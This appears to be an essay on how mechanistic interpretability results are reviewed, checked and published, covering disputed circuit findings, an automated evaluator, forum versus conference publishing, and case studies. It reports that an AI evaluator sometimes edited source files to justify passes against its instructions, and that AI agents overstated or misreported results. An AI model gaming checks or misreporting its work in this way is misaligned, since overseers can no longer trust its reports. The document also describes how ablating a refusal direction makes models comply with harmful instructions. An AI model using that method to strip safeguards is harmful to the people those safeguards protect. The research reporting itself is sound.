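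They then went through the earlier evidence and found that most of it fitted their own account equally well. For instance, the output scores would match the predicted traces under either account, because the traces also reflect how many cosets two rearrangements share. But they couldn't find the stored matrices or the matrix multiplication, except in a simple case where each matrix is the number 1 or −1. The disagreement was friendly, and Stander and colleagues thanked Chughtai for helpful discussions and Nanda for telling them to "not hold back" for fear of offending him.

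A reviewer could not have settled this disagreement by reading either paper. Both teams presented measurements, tested their theory by removing parts of the network, and released their code, but they gave opposite reports of what was in the weights. To check, a reviewer would have had to train or download a network and know what to look for in it. Stander and colleagues searched all 156 subgroups of the group of 120 rearrangements, along with their cosets, for the best match to each neuron. A reviewer of the first paper had no reason to do that. But a careful reader could have noticed that Chughtai and colleagues left a gap, because they worked out exactly how the neurons multiply only for one-by-one matrices, and the main ones were four by four.

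*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) found that each earlier team was partly right. The main matrices act on points in four-dimensional space. The networks had learned five evenly spaced points, and every matrix only rearranges these points. A three-dimensional equivalent is a tetrahedron, which can be turned or reflected so that its corners swap places. Each neuron corresponds to one of 25 pairs of points. Weights built in this way fit both the matrix pattern and the coset pattern, and Wu and colleagues proved that any weights that fit both must have this form.

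The earlier teams had each found a real property of individual neurons, but neither had fully explained how the neurons work together. The new account also explained the first paper's puzzling finding that networks learned one set of four-by-four matrices much more often than another. The more common set needs as few as 25 neurons, while the other needs at least 100.

Wu and colleagues used a stricter test than either earlier team. They turned their explanation into a program that guarantees a network's minimum accuracy without trying every input. The program can only take shortcuts if the explanation is good, because it has to allow for every way the real network might differ from the idealised one. On the 100 networks they trained, the program took 0.75 seconds per network on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for trying every input, and it guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the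 networks. A similar program that relied only on cosets could not guarantee any accuracy for any network.

Wu and colleagues pointed out that this doesn't refute the coset account, because they may have made overly pessimistic assumptions when they turned it into a program. Their own explanation also failed for about half of the networks. They could see how many of these departed from it, but they claimed to understand only the other half. They discovered the gap because the guarantees failed. The earlier tests would not have revealed it, since all the networks had the properties that the two earlier papers described.

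They also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network where the coset account could not apply, and the results went in the same direction. A reviewer would probably have counted those interventions among the strongest evidence in the paper. Peer review did help Wu and colleagues, who thanked their anonymous reviewers for suggestions that made the paper clearer. Clarity matters in a paper this technical, but improving it is different from catching a wrong explanation.

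The reconciliation came 20 months after the first preprint, and later papers still describe the dispute differently. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), which appeared seven months after the reconciliation, describes the coset paper as "refuting" the first paper's claim that networks use the same algorithm for every group. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) cites all three papers together as evidence that the mathematics of matrix representations is useful for describing learned circuits. *Can small transformers learn the language of Coxeter groups?* (2026) treats the case as a reminder that experts can disagree about what a model has learned. Readers who each found only one of these descriptions would get rather different ideas of how well the original result had survived.

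### Judging research by running it

A reviewer who ran the code would have had a better chance of noticing problems, and Bai and colleagues tested whether an AI system could do this. They chose mechanistic interpretability because its claims are usually specific enough to test by rerunning an experiment. Of the 30 pieces of research in their sample, AI agents had produced 20, half by replicating known results and half by investigating open questions, such as how a model detects sarcasm. The other ten were code repositories by human researchers. One replication task was Heimersheim and Janiak's docstring circuit, so a forum post served as a benchmark alongside conference papers.

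Bai and colleagues' system, MechEvalAgent, uses the coding tool Claude Code to read a project's plan, code and write-up and answer a checklist of pass-or-fail questions. Some are about coherence, such as whether the conclusions match the recorded results. Others are about reproducibility, which the system tests by running the code and having a separate session repeat the experiment without seeing the original report. The rest ask whether the finding holds for another model or new examples. They ran each evaluation three times and marked an item as failed if it failed in any run. Three of the researchers also answered the checklist by hand, with one person assigned to each project.

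More than 90% of the projects failed at least one reproducibility check, and 80% failed at least one coherence check. The human evaluators found 87 problems, and the system found 67 of these plus another 51 that the humans had missed. The system and the evaluators agreed on more than 80% of checklist items. When the system couldn't run the code, or could read only the report, agreement fell to about 45%, which is no better than tossing a coin.

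Some of the problems were serious. In one replication, an AI agent claimed that its results "strongly" supported a circuit that had retained −4.2% of the model's performance. In another, the agent calculated a key correlation from only the first 20 examples, which a reader of the report could not have known. The full dataset gave 0.72 instead of 0.66, so the mistake had made the result look worse. One of the human repositories lacked the code for two of the experiments in the paper, and another contained a notebook that wouldn't open.

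At least three of the ten human projects had passed review at NeurIPS or ICLR. If more than 90% of all 30 projects failed at least one reproducibility check, at most two passed them all, so at least one of those three failed a check. But a missing package or a broken notebook makes a result harder to check without making it false, and under the three-run rule a single harsh judgement was enough for a failure. Bai and colleagues also didn't compare reviewed with unreviewed work, and ten human projects would be too few for that.

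The system also made mistakes. In early runs it sometimes edited the source files to justify a pass, even though its instructions forbade this. It tended to be lenient when the checklist was ambiguous. It missed 20 problems that humans found, including a score that an AI agent had presented as an average over several tasks when it came from only one. The human evaluators had also written the paper, so they had an interest in the system doing well, although they filled in the checklist independently.

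Even so, the system was much faster, taking about one hour for a human-written repository, while the human evaluators needed 3.35 hours on average. If one person had spent 3.35 hours on each of the 21,575 papers submitted to NeurIPS in 2025, the total would have been about 72,000 hours, or roughly 40 years of full-time work. No conference will get that much work from volunteers, but a conference could run an automated check on every submission that includes code.

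Running the code would not have settled the group-composition dispute, because Chughtai and colleagues' code could give the same numbers every time and those numbers would still fit two explanations. An automated check is good at finding a result that doesn't match its description, but it takes someone with another idea to find a better explanation for a correct result.

### A correction in the comments

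Readers sometimes review results informally. One example involves a well-known circuit of 26 attention heads in GPT-2 Small, an early language model, that helps the model complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The researchers who found the circuit published a paper, which ICLR accepted for its 2023 conference, and a LessWrong post about what they had learned from the project.

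Under that post, a researcher reported testing the circuit again with causal scrubbing, which replaces activity inside the model with activity from other prompts wherever the proposed explanation implies that this shouldn't matter. If the explanation were complete, the model would prefer "Mary" as strongly as before. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) report in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* that only a fraction of the original preference survived, so the circuit explained less than the circuit paper's own measure had suggested. The commenter was unsure how to interpret the numbers, so the comment was a partial correction, not a refutation.

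The commenter had a different test available and was curious enough to use it, which showed how much the choice of measure mattered. A normal review or an automated rerun would have been unlikely to show this. A conference reviewer could have objected to the original measure but could not have said how much difference another would make, and a system like MechEvalAgent would probably have reproduced the published number and passed it. Stander and colleagues did the same kind of check on a much larger scale, which took a whole paper and, by their own account, "extensive effort".

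Public comments can also catch overlooked earlier work. In 2025, a preprint reported that sparse autoencoders find apparently meaningful features even in language models with random weights. Lan and colleagues describe the discussion of it on X as useful, with its authors defending some claims and clearing up misunderstandings. Sam Marks wrote there that the experiment had "been done at least 3 times". Lucy Farnik, a co-author, publicly agreed that another researcher's interpretation of the paper was probably right. Reviewers are also supposed to notice missing prior work, but a paper usually has only a few reviewers, and they may not know about an experiment described in a blog post.

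However, comments like these depend on luck, because most results never attract a reader willing to rerun them. The circuit in GPT-2 Small was one of the most famous results in the field, and even so, a reader of the conference paper would have no reason to look for a correction under a separate forum post.

### Making review continuous

Lan and colleagues want to organise this scattered checking. They open with the group-composition dispute and argue that people in medicine or finance can't rely on interpretability while such conflicts are possible. They propose a public platform that would supplement peer review and stay open for as long as anyone had something to add. Researchers would post replications, failed experiments, criticisms and partial results too small for a paper, along with the code. Others could comment on a single graph or continue an unfinished experiment.

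The platform would also have a page for each claim, collecting evidence from several papers and linking to the assumptions and results on which the claim depends. If someone showed that one of these was false, the system would mark the claim as doubtful and alert anyone following it. In the group-composition case, this could have helped authors citing the first or second paper to find the third easily. It would not have sped up the reconciliation, which took new mathematics and 100 trained networks.

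Over time, users would turn good practice into short guidelines for reviewers and professional auditors. Lan and colleagues give a hypothetical example of a model that reads descriptions of symptoms and flags possible heart attacks. Researchers identify the components responsible by measuring how much each one raises the probability of the label "urgent". The auditors reproduce the result, but when they measure how much each component favours "urgent" over "not urgent", several of the components the researchers had identified have little effect or the opposite effect. The study was otherwise well designed, but it used the wrong measure. A reviewer from outside the field could use a guideline to check for this error.

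Some researchers will object that the field is too young for standards, or that its methods change too quickly. Lan and colleagues reply that the guidelines should be minimal and easy to revise, and that basic techniques such as swapping activity between prompts are likely to last. This is reasonable, but the group-composition case shows the limits of a checklist, since both teams did the causal tests that most guidelines would include.

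Finding people to do the work is a harder problem. Lan and colleagues admit that they have no users yet and that checking small parts of other people's papers brings little prestige. They hope public profiles will help by letting researchers build a portfolio of reviews and replications, much as programmers do on the code-sharing site GitHub. The platform would also record everyone who contributed to a result. But a portfolio only helps a researcher if employers and admissions committees look at it, and they have little reason to do so until many good researchers have one. LessWrong already has public profiles, but even Google DeepMind's posts there often get few comments.

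Credit could also cause arguments. If one person posts a partial result, another finds the error in it and a third turns the corrected version into a conference paper, a contribution log can show who did what but doesn't settle who should be an author. People worried about competitors may wait to post until their paper is ready, which would defeat much of the purpose. Critics, especially junior ones, may prefer to be anonymous, but then they can't easily use their criticism in a job application. Lan and colleagues suggest letting reviewers reveal their names later.

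To deal with spam and poor comments, the proposed platform would let users filter for verified experts. It would choose these experts by reputation and references, as conferences choose reviewers. Filtering would keep discussions readable, but it could also hide a newcomer's good objection. The platform would also offer several views of the same discussion so that no single group controls what everyone sees, which would require more moderation.

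Paying people to replicate results may be more dependable than relying on volunteers. Lan and colleagues mention Second Look Research, an organisation that aims to produce open replications of interpretability and AI safety research. Such an organisation can assign someone to an unglamorous result, which a voluntary platform can't. It would still have to choose a few papers from the thousands that appear each year, and it is unlikely to prioritise a result by an unknown author.

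## Which readers each venue reaches

This checking depends on the right people seeing a result. For several years, two groups of researchers used similar methods to study the insides of language models but read little of each other's published work.

### Two communities with one subject

The NLP interpretability community formed first. Its members began publishing studies of how neural networks represent grammar around 2016. Many struggled to find an audience until 2018, when the first BlackboxNLP workshop was held. It quickly became one of the most popular workshops at any ACL conference, and ACL added an interpretability track to its main conference in 2020.

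The wider machine learning field took little notice. Saphra and Wiegreffe explain that "machine learning" at the time mostly meant image recognition. At ICML 2020, more than three times as many papers cited CVPR, a computer vision conference, as cited any ACL conference.

Interpretability research on images mostly relied on saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a network's answer. Researchers were already losing confidence in these maps when Chris Olah coined "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish his study of circuits from them. His approach was new in computer vision, but when the Circuits researchers turned to language models in 2021, academics had already been studying those models' attention heads, single neurons and internal representations for years.

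The people who followed them often came from outside NLP, and some from outside machine learning. Many believed that language models could threaten human survival and that understanding them would reduce the danger. They mostly shared results outside academic venues until mid-2023. Many academics didn't know about the discussions on the forums, and Saphra and Wiegreffe suggest that the people posting there may have taken the academics' absence as a lack of interest.

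The two groups couldn't be told apart by method alone. In a popular 2022 guide, Neel Nanda wrote that mechanistic interpretability "feels distinct" and pointed to its culture and research taste. He counted activation patching as mechanistic. This technique copies activity from one run of a model into another to find which parts affect the output. But he didn't count the ROME paper, which he credited with the technique and which used it to edit a model.

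According to Saphra and Wiegreffe's timeline, the first conference papers to use the label "mechanistic interpretability" appeared at ICLR in 2023. This made the new work much more visible to academics, some of whom found it familiar.

### Complaints about reinvention

Activation patching is wrongly credited to the 2022 ROME paper. Saphra and Wiegreffe trace the technique to two papers from 2020. Such mistakes spread easily because popular tutorials on mechanistic interpretability often start their reading lists in 2021 or 2022. A newcomer can work through one carefully and still miss the first five years of research on language models.

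Repeating old mistakes is a bigger problem, and probes are the best example. NLP researchers began training these simple classifiers on models' internal activity in about 2016. They soon found that, without careful controls, many probes seemed to extract more information from random numbers than from a trained model's representations. By 2019 critics were asking for proper baselines. In 2023 the NLP researcher Jacob Andreas joked on Twitter that it was the time of year "when we reinvent probing again".

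A similar problem later arose with sparse autoencoders. A 2025 preprint found apparently meaningful features in models with random weights, and Korznikov and colleagues tested the method against random baselines in 2026. The older literature could not have shown whether sparse autoencoders work, but it would have suggested which control to run first. NLP researchers had also been studying sparse representations since at least 2018.

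Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, complained in more detail about a 2023 paper on reading and controlling a model's internal representations. He called the work important, but said it failed to engage with a large body of research from the previous five years. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, that research included direct precedents and better baselines. Dan Hendrycks, one of the paper's authors and the director of the Center for AI Safety, has called the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability "misguided", as Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* reported in late 2025. So the problem probably extended beyond mechanistic interpretability. People who came to language models through AI safety had often not read the NLP literature.

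One of the weaker complaints came from Yoav Artzi, who compared one result to an example from a 2014 paper on word meanings but granted that current models probably do the same thing much better. Showing that an old effect also occurs in a large language model can be worth a paper, as long as the authors say where the effect first appeared.

Nanda said in 2023 that most academic interpretability research did not scale to large models and had little bearing on his own work, though he named several academic groups as exceptions. He also admitted that he found literature reviews tedious and probably did too few of them, which makes his judgement of such a large literature somewhat less reliable.

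Research on induction heads supports part of his case. Academics had already described single attention heads with predictable behaviour, but Olsson and colleagues explained how two heads work together. Saphra and Wiegreffe treat this as a real advance and say it excited the NLP community. On a BlackboxNLP panel in 2023, Nanda conceded that mechanistic researchers had started submitting to general machine learning conferences but not to the specialist NLP venues. ACL's embargo on preprints discouraged them until ACL dropped it in 2024.

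### What has changed by 2026

The label "mechanistic interpretability" no longer separates the groups. Academics adopted it partly because students and funders were looking for it, as Saphra and Wiegreffe acknowledge: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients." Meetings now often have speakers from both backgrounds. Khanbayov and Kurban also counted a growing number of main-track papers, which suggests that far more of the work appears where academics will see it.

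Academics now seem to read the labs' websites too. Lederman, a philosopher, and Mahowald, a linguist, reproduced Anthropic's introspection result on an open model. Some mechanistic interpretability researchers have also taken up tools from linguistics and cognitive science.

Attendance had changed less, at least by late 2024. In a talk at BlackboxNLP that November, Saphra and Wiegreffe reported that mechanistic researchers rarely came to that workshop or to ACL conferences, despite invitations. A year later, Transformer described the same frustration using remarks from 2023 and 2024 that Saphra and Wiegreffe had already collected, so it is poor evidence that the problem persisted. Authors who want linguists to see a result may still not reach them with an ICML paper.

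AI safety researchers may also get their own journal. In *An alignment journal*, which was online by May 2026, the journal's founders invited people to register as authors, reviewers and editors. They described peer review in alignment research as "particularly fragmented", partly because some kinds of work have no suitable group of reviewers. Interpretability needs such a journal less than most alignment research does, since conferences already accept interpretability papers. A journal for alignment researchers also wouldn't bring in many people from NLP.

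### Krueger's case for academic writing

In 2023 David Krueger, an AI professor now at the University of Montreal, posted *Publish or perish* on the forums. He described several conversations in which he urged safety researchers outside universities and the big AI companies to submit their work to machine learning venues. They told him that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, didn't know how to write such papers, and didn't have time. He concluded that funders should make grants conditional on "legible outputs".

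Krueger also suggested, cynically, that researchers who don't publish become gatekeepers, because anyone interested in the topic has to ask them about it. Not publishing also keeps away more skilled people who might show that the work is wrong. He added that he wasn't accusing anyone of bad motives. Commenters were unconvinced. One pointed out that anybody can follow a link to a forum post, while many journals charge for access. Another thought that people who publish only on LessWrong risk having their ideas taken without credit. The same commenter offered a simpler explanation: people find academic writing boring and frustrating, so they exaggerate its drawbacks. This explanation seems more likely than a hidden wish to avoid competition.

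A supporter of Krueger made a better argument, based on incentives. Authors do nearly all the work of publishing, but most of the benefit goes to other people. If authors weigh that work only against what they get out of it, they will publish less than would be best for the field. The argument is sound, but it applies to any clear public write-up, including a good forum post, so it doesn't show that the extra effort should go into peer review.

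Krueger's main critic in the comments had worked full-time on alignment for two years without writing a peer-reviewed paper about it. The critic thought that, for some people and projects, publishing at a machine learning conference would at least halve the time left for working things out and explaining them to other safety researchers. If so, publication would not be worth the time, because academics who care about AI risk were already explaining the subject to their colleagues and would continue to.

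This is much higher than Nanda's estimate of somewhat more than 10 to 20% of a project, mostly because the two count different things. The critic included cases where the hope of publication changes which project someone chooses, and said that none of their own work would suit a machine learning conference. Nanda also thought that the biggest burden was shaping results to please reviewers, and that it could become extremely large if it influenced the choice of project. A typical circuit study doesn't require choosing a different project, so the lower figure is a better guide for interpretability.

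Some of that time is useful. Other researchers who argued with Nanda about this estimated that pure waste, such as reformatting columns or running an experiment with an obvious result because a reviewer wanted it, takes up no more than 5% of a project. In their experience, the rest of the time often made a paper considerably clearer and more rigorous. These are all personal estimates from experienced authors, and a first paper will take longer.

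Krueger also claimed, at least in his supporters' version of the argument, that publication exposes duplicated work. One supporter warned that it is easy to believe you are making progress when reviewers would quickly recognise the work as a repeat. The complaints about reinvention show that duplication was common enough to annoy people. But Belinkov, Andreas and the others complained on Twitter, where they had come across the work. The overlap came to light because people who knew the older literature saw the new papers. Peer review guarantees a few expert readers, which is valuable to an unknown author, but an ordinary preprint can also reach such readers.

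The claim about skill rests mainly on testimony. The same supporter, who wrote regularly for both forums and academic venues, said that reviewed work demanded clearer thinking. They worried that people who had never written a paper couldn't judge what they were giving up, and might be unable to move to academic venues later. Even so, they recommended starting with arXiv, which gives much of the benefit without the effort of going through review. They also thought that many forum posts should be clearer, and that clearer posts would take much less work to turn into papers.

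The critic said that academics do read blogs, and that researchers often write a blog post to make a conference paper easier to follow. A post without safety jargon might therefore reach academics about as well as a paper, for far less effort. The logit lens supports this, since nostalgebraist's post had no reviewers or institution behind it and academics now use and cite the method widely. But it is an exceptional case. Before 2023, hundreds of academics were working on the same kind of model, and many of them didn't know about the forums where much of the new research appeared.

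The critic's posts evidently worked in combination with a lot of email. The critic wrote some posts specifically for neuroscientists, emailed researchers for comments before publishing, and sent them questions about their papers. They were confident that this had made their ideas far better known among neuroscientists than papers would have. Researchers sometimes told the critic that they might be the first outsider, apart from reviewers, to read a paper in detail. A supporter of Krueger's replied that few people are so proactive, and that a junior researcher without a PhD would find it harder to be taken seriously.

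Some people on the forums didn't want to copy academia at all. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Publish or perish* wanted tags that separate long, rigorous work from quick notes. They said someone had proposed this type of publishing for neuroscience in about 2003, with credit for reviewing, but the field's culture was too fixed to adopt it. Tags would help forum readers find careful work but wouldn't reach people who never visit the forum.

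Opinion on the forums seems to have moved towards Krueger's view. A later commenter on *Publish or perish* reported "significant movement in this direction" over two years. Another, who had defended the sincerity of researchers who didn't publish, now agreed that more of them should publish. They wrote that the plan had always been to do the research first and tell the world when the time was right, and that "now we are out of time".

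### Where readers find results

Social media probably matters more than any formal venue for spreading news of a major result. Adam Gleave, who founded the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, told Transformer that people have usually already seen a conference's big papers on Twitter. The reinvention complaints also support this, since they show NLP academics responding to mechanistic research there. But Gleave was talking about big papers. Someone with 50 followers can post a careful circuit study and get no response, and academics who don't use Twitter won't see even famous work there.

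People at AI safety organisations are also impatient with conference schedules. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier "is like three years in the rest of the world". An author can reach the laboratory teams without waiting for a conference, because these teams clearly follow each other's web pages and posts. Google DeepMind's team took the idea for its progress updates from Anthropic's, and Alibaba's researchers analysed the J-lens within weeks of its release.

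Search matters more for readers who arrive later. In a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter claimed that even academics mostly use Google. Researchers who replied disagreed. One uses ordinary Google only for the basics of a subject, and otherwise starts with Google Scholar and follows the citations. Another had spent several years compiling evidence for governments and companies, and couldn't recall ever including a forum post. These are anecdotes, but scholarly indexes are also known to cover the forums poorly. A literature review can therefore miss a post that thousands of people read in its first week two years earlier.

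The number of readers can therefore be misleading. A curated LessWrong post goes out to a large mailing list, while a peer-reviewed paper gets hundreds or thousands of reads, according to a rough estimate from the same discussion. For a claim about how a model handles grammar, ten readers who have worked on grammar in language models may be more useful than several thousand who haven't, because they are more likely to know of an earlier experiment and to have the data for a new one.

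A forum's reputation also affects who will follow a link to it. Krueger told Transformer that until recently most academics regarded alignment research as "very fringe". Saphra compared their suspicion to how people feel about someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". LessWrong publishes technical research alongside posts on subjects such as transhumanism, and Krueger has written that some of its users' confident claims put off established academics. A sceptical professor might well read a circuit study as an arXiv PDF but ignore the same text on LessWrong. This probably matters less now that AI safety has become a popular subject in computer science departments.

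Citations can show some of this traffic, but there doesn't seem to be a full count of how often the two communities cite each other. Saphra and Wiegreffe's reference list includes forum posts, Anthropic's web articles and many tweets, so academics can cite informal work if they want to. But the two were writing a history of the field, which gave them a reason to look for it. The reading lists that begin in 2021 suggest that references in the other direction were scarcer, at least in 2024.

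Good evidence about where hiring managers look is also scarce. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had recently vetted applicants for a small team called Dovetail, told Transformer that hiring is much easier when he already knows the person and doesn't have to vet them from scratch. One small team can't represent the large laboratories, but anyone with many applicants faces the same problem. Applications to MATS, a training programme that pairs new researchers with mentors, rose about 20-fold in three years, so its selectors can't know most applicants. A post that the right person has read may be enough for an applicant with good contacts, but one without contacts benefits more from work that a stranger can assess quickly.

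Talks can reach people who would never click on a link to the work. BlackboxNLP invited mechanistic researchers onto its 2023 panel for this purpose, and Saphra and Wiegreffe's 2024 talk presented the history of the split to an audience that knew one side of it from experience. Some critics of Redwood Research, a safety non-profit that published much of its work only on the Alignment Forum, suggested that its staff visit a few academic groups, which might do more than peer-reviewed papers. The effects of talks are hard to measure because conversations afterwards don't produce citations, but talks are one of the few ways for an author to choose an audience directly.

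### Reasons to limit the audience

Some safety researchers have worried about reaching too many people, because an engineer who understands why a network works may get ideas for building a more powerful one. In a 2023 forum post on whether to publish mechanistic interpretability research, Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan proposed that authors compare how much a finding would help alignment with how much it would help capabilities. Authors would publish low-risk work widely, but first show high-risk work to a small number of trusted people and organisations. Saphra and Wiegreffe cite Hobbhahn and Chan as an example of people who advocated against publication, though their proposal was narrower than that.

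Neither of them opposed publication in general. Chan co-authored the first group-composition paper, which ICML accepted that year, and helped organise the field's first ICML workshop in 2024.

The most direct reply was that open publication should help interpretability more than capabilities, because very few people work on interpretability and a great many work on capabilities. Research in Dan Hendrycks' field, "transparency" (an older name for much the same subject), gave some support to this. Dan H, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum, wrote that such research hadn't so far affected general capabilities, and took this as evidence that it favoured safety.

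Other researchers thought this record was reassuring only because interpretability didn't work very well yet. One imagined a tool that could show how the game-playing system AlphaGo chooses its moves, in enough detail that a programmer could write out the method by hand and discard the network. Such a tool would surely help people build better systems. On this view, understanding a network makes it easier both to control and to improve, and nobody can reliably predict whether a given finding will help more with control or with improvement. This is a serious problem for Hobbhahn and Chan's proposal, because an author has to make that prediction before deciding whom to show the work to.

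Participants also disagreed about whether interpretability had already sped up AI. One argued that Olah's articles were common in machine learning courses, so people must think they make better engineers. Another replied that teachers use them because they are interesting and well presented, and that working engineers learn more from advice on debugging. They discussed a bet on whether any of Olah's interpretability work would appear in a top-ten reading list chosen by good engineers. Such a survey would measure what engineers find useful, but that alone wouldn't show that interpretability has sped up AI.

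Keeping tools private also slows interpretability a great deal if the field advances as software does, through thousands of users who complain, fix bugs and add options. A small group could perhaps develop the field in private if progress came from one great insight, but the field's history so far looks much more like software. Neuronpedia's tools, the open circuit-tracing code and the many small corrections to the logit lens all came from people building on public work.

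Private circulation also limits authors to readers they already know and trust. Krueger complained about this habit, which excludes the readers most likely to recognise an old idea under a new name. The trusted organisations might include companies that train frontier models, which are the best placed to turn a finding into a more capable system. Anthropic reviews hazardous findings internally, but an independent researcher has to rely on friends.

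Showing work privately first therefore makes the most sense when a result points directly to a cheaper or more effective way to train models. Few interpretability results do. It is hard to see how someone would use Smith and colleagues' negative results on sparse autoencoders, or a circuit for completing Python docstrings, to build a more dangerous model.

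## Matching the result to a route and combining routes

An author who decides to publish openly still has to choose where to start and how many further versions to write. In a 2025 guide for newcomers, Neel Nanda lists four outputs, from least to most effort: a blog post, an arXiv paper, a workshop paper and a conference paper. He says it is fine for beginners to start with posts, but thinks people tend to overestimate the standard needed for arXiv or a workshop. The order is approximate, since a four-page workshop paper on one attention head can take less work than a full preprint. The list leaves out laboratory websites and journals such as TMLR.

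### Science first, packaging later

In *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers*, Nanda tells the people he supervises to spend most of a project doing the best science they can. Near the end, they work out how to present the work to conference reviewers. Before uploading the paper to arXiv, they undo any changes they made for reviewers that made it noticeably worse. He thinks reviewers favour work that looks new and exciting, and undervalue careful replications and negative results. An author who thinks about reviewers from the start may therefore choose a worse project.

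Nanda admits that he is "in a fortunate position here". He has a team at Google DeepMind and a large readership, so one more accepted paper makes little difference to him. He accepts that a first-author paper at a top conference could really help many of his readers, especially if it is their first or second.

It makes sense for a student who needs that paper to plan the experiments early, because comparing a method with a strong alternative or repeating an experiment on a second model can take weeks. Those experiments usually improve the science too. Only the wording, emphasis and page limit can wait until late, since rewriting an introduction takes days. Nanda suggests switching to writing about a month before the deadline. Before that, he wants authors to recheck at least three quarters of the experiments worth mentioning and, if they can, to repeat the crucial ones in a different way.

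Some useful material won't fit in a paper. Nanda regrets how often researchers throw away their practical knowledge, such as which settings made an experiment fail or what they misunderstood for months. He likes to put it in an appendix or an accompanying blog post. Sharing this knowledge is a good reason to write a post even when the paper comes first.

### Three results and their versions

In 2022 Nanda had recently left Anthropic and was working independently on grokking, an odd pattern in how some small models learn. His example was addition modulo 113, where totals wrap around to zero at 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7. Nanda's *Interlude*, on his personal blog, explained that a model that sees 30% of the possible sums first memorises them, then much later in training abruptly learns to do the rest. He thought the blog was a poor place for a technical write-up, so he used it only to send readers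 elsewhere.

Nanda and Lieberum (2022) published the full account, *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, on the Alignment Forum on 15 August 2022. They reported that the trained model represents each number as an angle on a circle. The model adds two numbers by adding their angles, so on a circle of 113 steps, a sum of 120 ends at 7. It does this with identities such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.

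They also removed part of this algorithm from the model at different points in training, which should barely affect memorised answers. The damage grew smoothly as training went on, well before the model could do sums it hadn't seen. The model had apparently been building the general solution while its memorised answers hid the progress.

The post linked to a notebook with the code and interactive graphics. It also included ideas for further projects and a note that Nanda wanted to hire a research assistant, neither of which would usually go in a paper. ICLR's deadline was 44 days after the post, on 28 September. Authors received their reviews in early November, and *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023) went on arXiv on 12 January, so its authors had about two months to use the reviews before releasing the preprint. ICLR announced its decisions nine days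 after the preprint and chose the paper as a spotlight.

The post's most important claim was that grokking is closely related to phase changes, the sudden improvements that also occur when large models form induction heads. The later paper concentrated instead on the algorithm and on "progress measures", which track gradual changes inside a model before its behaviour changes. Nanda felt that he and his coauthors were squeezing two papers into one page limit.

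In a later review under the forum post, he wrote that submitting to ICLR had made the ideas, experiments and writing much better, though some of the more interesting speculation ended up in an appendix. He gave most of the credit for the improvement to Lawrence Chan, who did almost all the work to prepare the paper for reviewers. He guessed that ICLR accounted for less than half of the paper's benefit in drawing people into the field, and that going viral on Twitter did much more to make people aware of it. An author with neither a co-author like Chan nor many followers should expect more work and a smaller audience.

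Andy Arditi's work on why chat models refuse harmful requests began with a modest post, *Refusal mechanisms* (andyrdt, 2023), published under his username on 8 December 2023. It reported that patching a small set of attention heads in one Llama model was enough to make the model refuse harmless requests. Arditi said the experiments were insufficient to give a full picture of the circuit.

On 27 April 2024, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) announced a much simpler finding on the Alignment Forum. In *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, they reported that a single direction in the model's internal activity controls refusal. Let x be the list of numbers that represents the model's internal state at some point, and let r be the refusal direction, scaled to length 1. Replacing x with x − (r·x)r removes the part of x that lies along r. Models stopped refusing harmful instructions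 when the direction was removed, and refused harmless ones when it was added.

The team labelled the post a preview of an upcoming paper. When a reader asked for better measurements, Arditi replied that the team planned to test the altered models on web text, chat text and standard benchmarks. The team posted the paper, *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), to arXiv on 17 June. It covered 13 chat models with up to 72 billion parameters, and reported that removing the direction had little effect on their other abilities. The result about other abilities was probably the most important addition for a sceptical reader, because a model that can no longer understand requests might also stop refusing them.

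Arditi and colleagues also had to show what was new in their paper. Researchers already knew that models represent many concepts as directions, and others had looked for a refusal direction. According to Nanda, a co-author, the team had to explain that they had found much larger effects and covered more models. They presented the work at the ICML 2024 workshop on mechanistic interpretability and then in the NeurIPS 2024 main track. They revised the preprint in July and again on 30 October, after the NeurIPS decisions.

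Later work has complicated the title's claim. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) calculated separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal. Refusals on safety grounds had fairly similar directions, while refusals because a request was unclear or beyond the model's abilities had more distinct ones. Steering with any of the directions had much the same overall effect, but removing directions left other components of refusal in place. The 2024 experiments on harmful instructions still matter, but "a single direction" now looks too simple a description of refusal in general.

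Two teams developed sparse autoencoders for language models in 2023 and published their work in very different ways. Anthropic posted an informal note on early ideas by Bricken and colleagues on its website in May, then a full article there in October. The method became widely used even though Anthropic never published the article at a conference.

The other team had less reach and took the academic route. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) posted *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* as a preprint on 15 September, 13 days before ICLR's deadline. They trained autoencoders on the internal activity of small language models and found features that were easier to interpret than directions found by other methods. They also used the features to locate the causes of a model's behaviour more precisely, on the name-completion task that the 26-head GPT-2 circuit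 performs.

They also wrote a forum summary and presented a poster at a NeurIPS workshop that December, while the paper was under review at ICLR. The early preprint gave them a public date before Anthropic's full article came out. That priority would have been hard to recover if they had waited for ICLR's decision in January.

Counting from the first public version of each main finding gives these intervals:

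| Work | First public version | Days to preprint | Days to acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grokking | 15 August 2022, forum | 150 | 159 |
| Refusal direction | 27 April 2024, forum | 51 | About 150 |
| Sparse autoencoders, Cunningham and colleagues | 15 September 2023, arXiv | 0 | 122 |
| Sparse autoencoders, Anthropic | May 2023, lab website | No preprint | Not submitted |

The 122-day figure is correct only if ICLR kept to the decision date in its call for papers, 15 January 2024. Counting from the December post would add 141 days to each of the refusal figures.

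Anthropic has since made more use of arXiv. It posted its introspection study there in January 2026, about three months after publishing it on its own website. Even a lab that can easily find readers evidently sees some value in a standard academic copy.

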